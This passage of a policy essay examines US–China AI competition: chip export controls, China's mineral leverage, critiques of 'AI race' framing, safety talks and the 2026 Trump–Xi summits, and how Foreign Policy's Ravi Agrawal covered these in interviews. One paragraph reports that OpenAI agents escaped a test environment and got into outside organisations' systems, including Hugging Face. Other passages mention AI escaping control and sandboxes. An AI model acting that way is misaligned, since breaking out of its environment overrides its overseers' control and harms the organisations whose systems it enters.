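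The usual reply, made in the column in The Star, is that export controls can't have caused China's drive for self-reliance, because Xi launched "Made in China 2025", his plan to lead in key technologies, years before Washington got serious about controls. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, gives a different reply in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says that "the shot was fired" when the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and that Beijing saw dependence on the United States as a bad bet from then on.

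These replies are somewhat inconsistent. If Chhabra is right, American pressure did make China more determined, but earlier than the critics say. The column's point about dates doesn't rebut Castro's claim, because a policy can speed up something it didn't start. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had strong reasons to buy from Nvidia. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gave Huawei customers who had few alternatives.

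Chhabra's version still leads to the strong conclusion that selling chips again wouldn't restore the old dependence. Events in 2026 support him. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing held back most of the chips, even though Chinese companies wanted them. This also complicates Toner's prediction of a "huge victory" for China, because the Chinese government was in no hurry to take the chips. Castro could answer that Beijing is wary only because Washington has cut off supplies before. That would be a reason to regret the 2022 controls, but it gives little reason to expect benefits from lifting them now.

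The critics are more convincing about finished chips than about chipmaking tools. A ban on Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's, but a ban on tools makes it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. The hawks' own reasoning suggests that if Washington has to relax one of these bans, it should be the one on chips.

### Minerals as Chinese leverage

Miller ended his interview with how China could retaliate. It processes about 90 percent of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and it can shut American companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Tesla out of a market that he put at 20 percent of the global economy. China had already banned sales of both minerals to the United States, on 3 December 2024, when Miller spoke of it threatening to limit them.

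This leverage had affected American policy by October 2025, when the two governments agreed to a truce in which Washington suspended some of its export restrictions and Beijing paused limits on rare earths. McGuire thought that China gained more from the pause because it could use the time to close the technology gap, according to TBPN's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). The truce left the main chip controls in place, but it showed that Beijing could retaliate effectively against technology restrictions. Beijing may also have ways to retaliate besides minerals. A podcast introduction from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a study in which China led in 57 of 64 critical technologies.

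In February 2026, Agrawal discussed the pause with Kurt Campbell, Biden's former deputy secretary of state, in *What Is Trump's China Policy?* (Agrawal, 2026). Campbell said that Trump sometimes seemed to want a new relationship with China built on commercial deals, and at other times seemed to be taking a timeout to build up mineral reserves and the American military. The second reading would suit the hawks, because with its own mineral reserves the United States could tighten controls later with less fear of retaliation. Agrawal had mentioned the CHIPS Act, Biden's subsidies for American chip factories, in his introduction, but he next asked Campbell about Taiwan rather than whether chip controls were worth a shortage of minerals.

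China's hold on minerals will probably weaken sooner than the West's hold on chipmaking tools. A government willing to pay above the market price can open a refinery in a few years, while ASML's machines took decades to develop. Until those refineries exist, each new American export control risks prompting China to cut off mineral supplies again.

### Other guests on chips and China

Miller's December 2024 interview was unusual for the show. None of the episodes Foreign Policy described from late February to late November 2024 was devoted to chips or AI. The subject came up more often in 2025, partly because of a sponsor. That spring, Foreign Policy's *FP Live* page announced a conversation with Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs about the AI industry's vulnerabilities. In mid-2025, he and his colleague George Lee appeared in Foreign Policy's *Can China Catch Up on AI?*. The episode notes include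 the question "Who is winning this competition?" and describe a race for AI supremacy. The Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which Cohen and Lee run, sponsored the series, so their appearance is poor evidence of whom Agrawal would have chosen on his own.

Agrawal's guests on broader China policy included several people who had helped to make or carry out Biden's. Nicholas Burns, then the ambassador to China, appeared in September 2024. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China strategy in the White House, appeared in early 2025, a year before Campbell. The chip controls were part of the record they had to defend. The Burns episode did at least raise the opposing case in its title, "Is America's China Policy Too Hawkish?"

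## The case for cooperation and against the idea of a race

People who object to talk of an AI race usually think it is either inaccurate, because the United States and China want different things from AI, or harmful, because it encourages haste and makes governments less willing to talk. Someone can hold one view without the other. The nuclear arms race was real and dangerous, and a mistaken belief in an AI race could still do some good if it led Congress to fund research.

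*Foreign Policy* was publishing such objections before Agrawal ran it. In December 2019, when he was managing editor, it published an essay by Alex Pascal and Tim Hwang, also posted by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), which argued that it was "far from clear" what winning in AI would mean. They still called American leadership "imperative" but wanted Washington to use it to shape rules, with China's cooperation where possible.

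### Whether the two countries are in the same race

Iyengar (2023), in *Who's Winning the AI Race?*, reported that AI was not "a two-horse race", because development was speeding up around the world. He preferred Scharre's comparison with the Industrial Revolution to one with the space race. The Industrial Revolution had no finish line, but countries still competed, and Iyengar quoted Scharre as saying that the 1800s had "clear winners and losers", depending on how fast countries industrialised.

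Iyengar's point about the number of entrants now looks weak for the most capable models, since nearly all of them come from American or Chinese companies. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that everyone else has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed, and so accepts that there are two main competitors. Other countries matter more as suppliers of chips and hosts of data centres. A hawk can accept that and conclude that Washington needs more of these countries to help enforce its controls.

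Colin Kahl, who led policy at the Pentagon early in the Biden administration, has a more basic objection to the idea of a race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race". In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl says this treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, when the United States and China are not even converging on the same path to leadership.

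China's policies give him some support. Beijing's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI, including a penetration rate above 70 percent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. It sets no date for building the world's most capable model. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's approach to older causes, including technology's role in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and the Communist Party's need to control a huge society.

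Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on Chinese industry. If Chinese companies build cheap, efficient models because Beijing wants factories and hospitals to use them, the two countries' goals really do differ. But if the companies do so because they can't get enough chips, they are in the same race at a disadvantage and would return to the American approach if they had more chips. Both explanations are probably partly true. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which is also the goal of several American companies.

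RAND (2026) describes the competition as a "pentathlon" of related races, including a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, a race for military power and a race to adopt AI across the economy. This description fits the evidence better than calling the competition a single race or no race at all. China could lead in adoption with models a few months behind the best, so the United States would not decide the whole competition by limiting China's training of top models.

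Dan Wang, Agrawal's guest in 2023, has since questioned whether the AI race has a finish line. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming power over the rest. Unless that power took effect immediately, he argues, Chinese labs could follow closely, and the United States would lose its monopoly as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years.

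Much of the dispute depends on whether Wang is right. If AI can speed up its own development enough to make a short lead permanent, there is something like a finish line that it matters enormously to reach first. Otherwise, a lead of a few months may matter little more than it would in other industries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities Amodei means, how large the lead would be and how long it would last. He also notes that Amodei fears AI escaping human control, which could happen even to the country that came first.

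### Accidents and haste

In the 2023 AI issue, Cuéllar and Sheehan ask how to prevent catastrophic accidents between the two countries, a question about danger more than accuracy. Being ahead is little protection against some accidents. If a Chinese naval drone mistook an American patrol for an attack and opened fire, better American software would not have prevented it, and might not help the two governments work out what had happened before they retaliated. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and got into the internal systems of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. If they had got into a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had to decide whether this was an accident or an American attack.

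Neither scholar rejects an American lead. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI, a position a moderate hawk could share. Sheehan has stayed closer to the 2023 question. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accept that neither country is ready to slow down but think the two governments have plenty to discuss.

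Hawks can answer that a lead makes AI safer because it leaves time for testing. They are right that a country two years ahead can test a model for six months and still be in front, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States has little time for extra testing if it wants to stay ahead. A lead also improves safety only if companies choose to use the time for safety work.

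Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rapid AI development is leading to corner-cutting and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other, so faster development could make the world more stable.

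Kreps has identified a real danger, but I doubt that moving faster would reduce it. A government that believed its rival was weeks from a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to act first, and less time to check whether the belief was true. Brundage is more convincing, though the rivalry with China explains only part of the haste. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another for customers and staff, and would still compete if politicians stopped talking about China.

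### Companies and the race argument

For years, American technology companies have cited competition with China in policy arguments. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, photographed in April 2018, included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. Nvidia argues that selling chips to China helps the United States win, and hawks argue the opposite.

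This history is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company says that a particular rule would let China win. It doesn't refute the race framing, because a company can have a selfish reason for making a correct argument. Project Syndicate's *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026) says the industry seriously understates the risks in its case against regulation. It adds that governments can correct bad rules but may not be able to undo the consequences of releasing a dangerous technology too soon. A hawk who thinks the winner will gain a decisive advantage would reply that losing the race might be irreversible too.

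In *An AI Manhattan Project?*, published in *Foreign Policy*'s weekly China newsletter in September 2025, Palmer (2025) discussed why hawks had become more fixated on AI than on other technologies.

### Cooperation without trust

The most detailed case for talks published in Agrawal's magazine is *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, a September 2026 essay by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Singer (2026) proposes a series of narrow measures to prevent extreme risks, manage crises and develop ways for each side to check what the other is doing. He rejects full treaties for now because the two governments can't agree on which AI risks are most serious. He also disagrees with sceptics who expect progress only when China is desperate.

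One of his proposals is for American and Chinese technical experts to compare their general approaches to safety. They could discuss how to test more models for more kinds of threat, or how to keep a model from escaping its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it. The American experts could explain the broad criteria they used to decide who should get access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Both sides would withhold their specific methods for provoking dangerous behaviour and getting round safeguards, since a rival could use them to do harm.

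Such exchanges need little trust because, even as the two countries compete, each is safer if the other's models are less likely to escape. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon while both kept building missiles.

Verification is a serious obstacle to any larger agreement. Satellites could count missile silos, and inspectors could count the chips in a data centre they knew about, but the number of chips doesn't show what they are computing. Developers can also copy a finished model onto ordinary storage drives. Singer himself says that neither country has tools that can confidently establish whether a model is safe. These problems rule out a treaty limiting AI training for now. They matter much less for an exchange of testing methods, which gives each side something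 useful without requiring it to trust the other's promises. But Singer hopes that small deals will lead to more ambitious ones, and those will need verification tools that don't yet exist.

Hawks also have reason to doubt that China will reciprocate. To the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Two months later Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still linked to geopolitical competition.

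The signs have improved since then. Ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Singer (2026) called it "a much better time than 2024" for AI talks. In a column carried by Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke cites a report by the research group Concordia AI that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60 percent from June 2025 to April 2026. She thinks the harder task is to persuade Chinese officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding their country back. In an August essay in *Foreign Policy*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity". The papers and Xiao's essay show interest among Chinese experts but leave open whether the government would accept limits on Chinese companies.

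The nuclear record gives mixed support at best to another hawkish argument, that China will make concessions only if it is well behind, so Washington should extend its lead before it negotiates. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. Some of Nixon's supporters credited the American missile defence programme with persuading Moscow to negotiate, so leverage may have helped. Even so, a country that is far behind may see a proposed limit as a way to keep it behind.

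Trading chips for Chinese safety promises would be a poor deal for Washington, because it couldn't take the hardware back or check whether China kept its promises. Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to offer, as the Chinese delegation in Geneva understood, but people can support talks without supporting that trade, and Singer's narrow measures don't depend on it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

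The two governments planned an AI safety dialogue for mid-September 2026, and the Center for American Progress (2026) urged them to discuss the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. Trump and Xi were to meet at the White House on 24 September. Writing the day before in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined that Xi might answer a request to slow down by saying that if the Americans were worried about their AI, they should do something about it. The two objections to race framing conflict here, because if China really has different goals, it has less reason to help solve what it may see as an American problem.

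After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is close to what Singer had in mind for managing crises. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's systems, the channel would be useful, provided officials on both sides answered quickly and told the truth.

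Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) says Trump reported agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent's version is broader than the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is easier to disown because it rests on one side's spoken summary.

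None of the announced measures limits what either country may build. But they weaken the claim that calling AI competition a race blocks talks, since an administration with a plan called "Winning the AI Race" agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. In the month of the Shenzhen meeting, the administration also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. The race framing may still make larger agreements harder, because any limit on American companies would look like an advantage for China.

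### How far Agrawal pressed the case on air

Agrawal's magazine has given critics of the race a good deal of space, but he did little to press their case in some of his main interviews on chips and China. He introduced the Scharre interview with talk of an arms race, and in the published Miller transcript he didn't ask about AI accidents or talks with China. Wang would have been a good guest to argue that there is no finish line, but he made that argument long after his FP Live appearance.

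These interviews are only a sample. Agrawal also interviewed Jared Bernstein, former chair of Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, in October 2025, and Elizabeth Economy, who had advised Biden's commerce secretary on China, in November. Either conversation could change this account, although their government jobs don't show what they think of the race.

Agrawal's best-documented opportunity to test the case for cooperation came when Mitter compared AI talks to the nuclear diplomacy of Nixon and Mao's time. The comparison was open to challenge because Nixon signed his nuclear agreements with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, while Mao's China stayed outside arms control. Agrawal could have asked why China would behave differently over AI.

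Agrawal instead asked about "strategic stability." In nuclear policy, the term describes a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first, so the question could have led back to AI. Mitter took it as a question about world order and said China wanted to present itself, rather than the United States, as the pivot of global stability.
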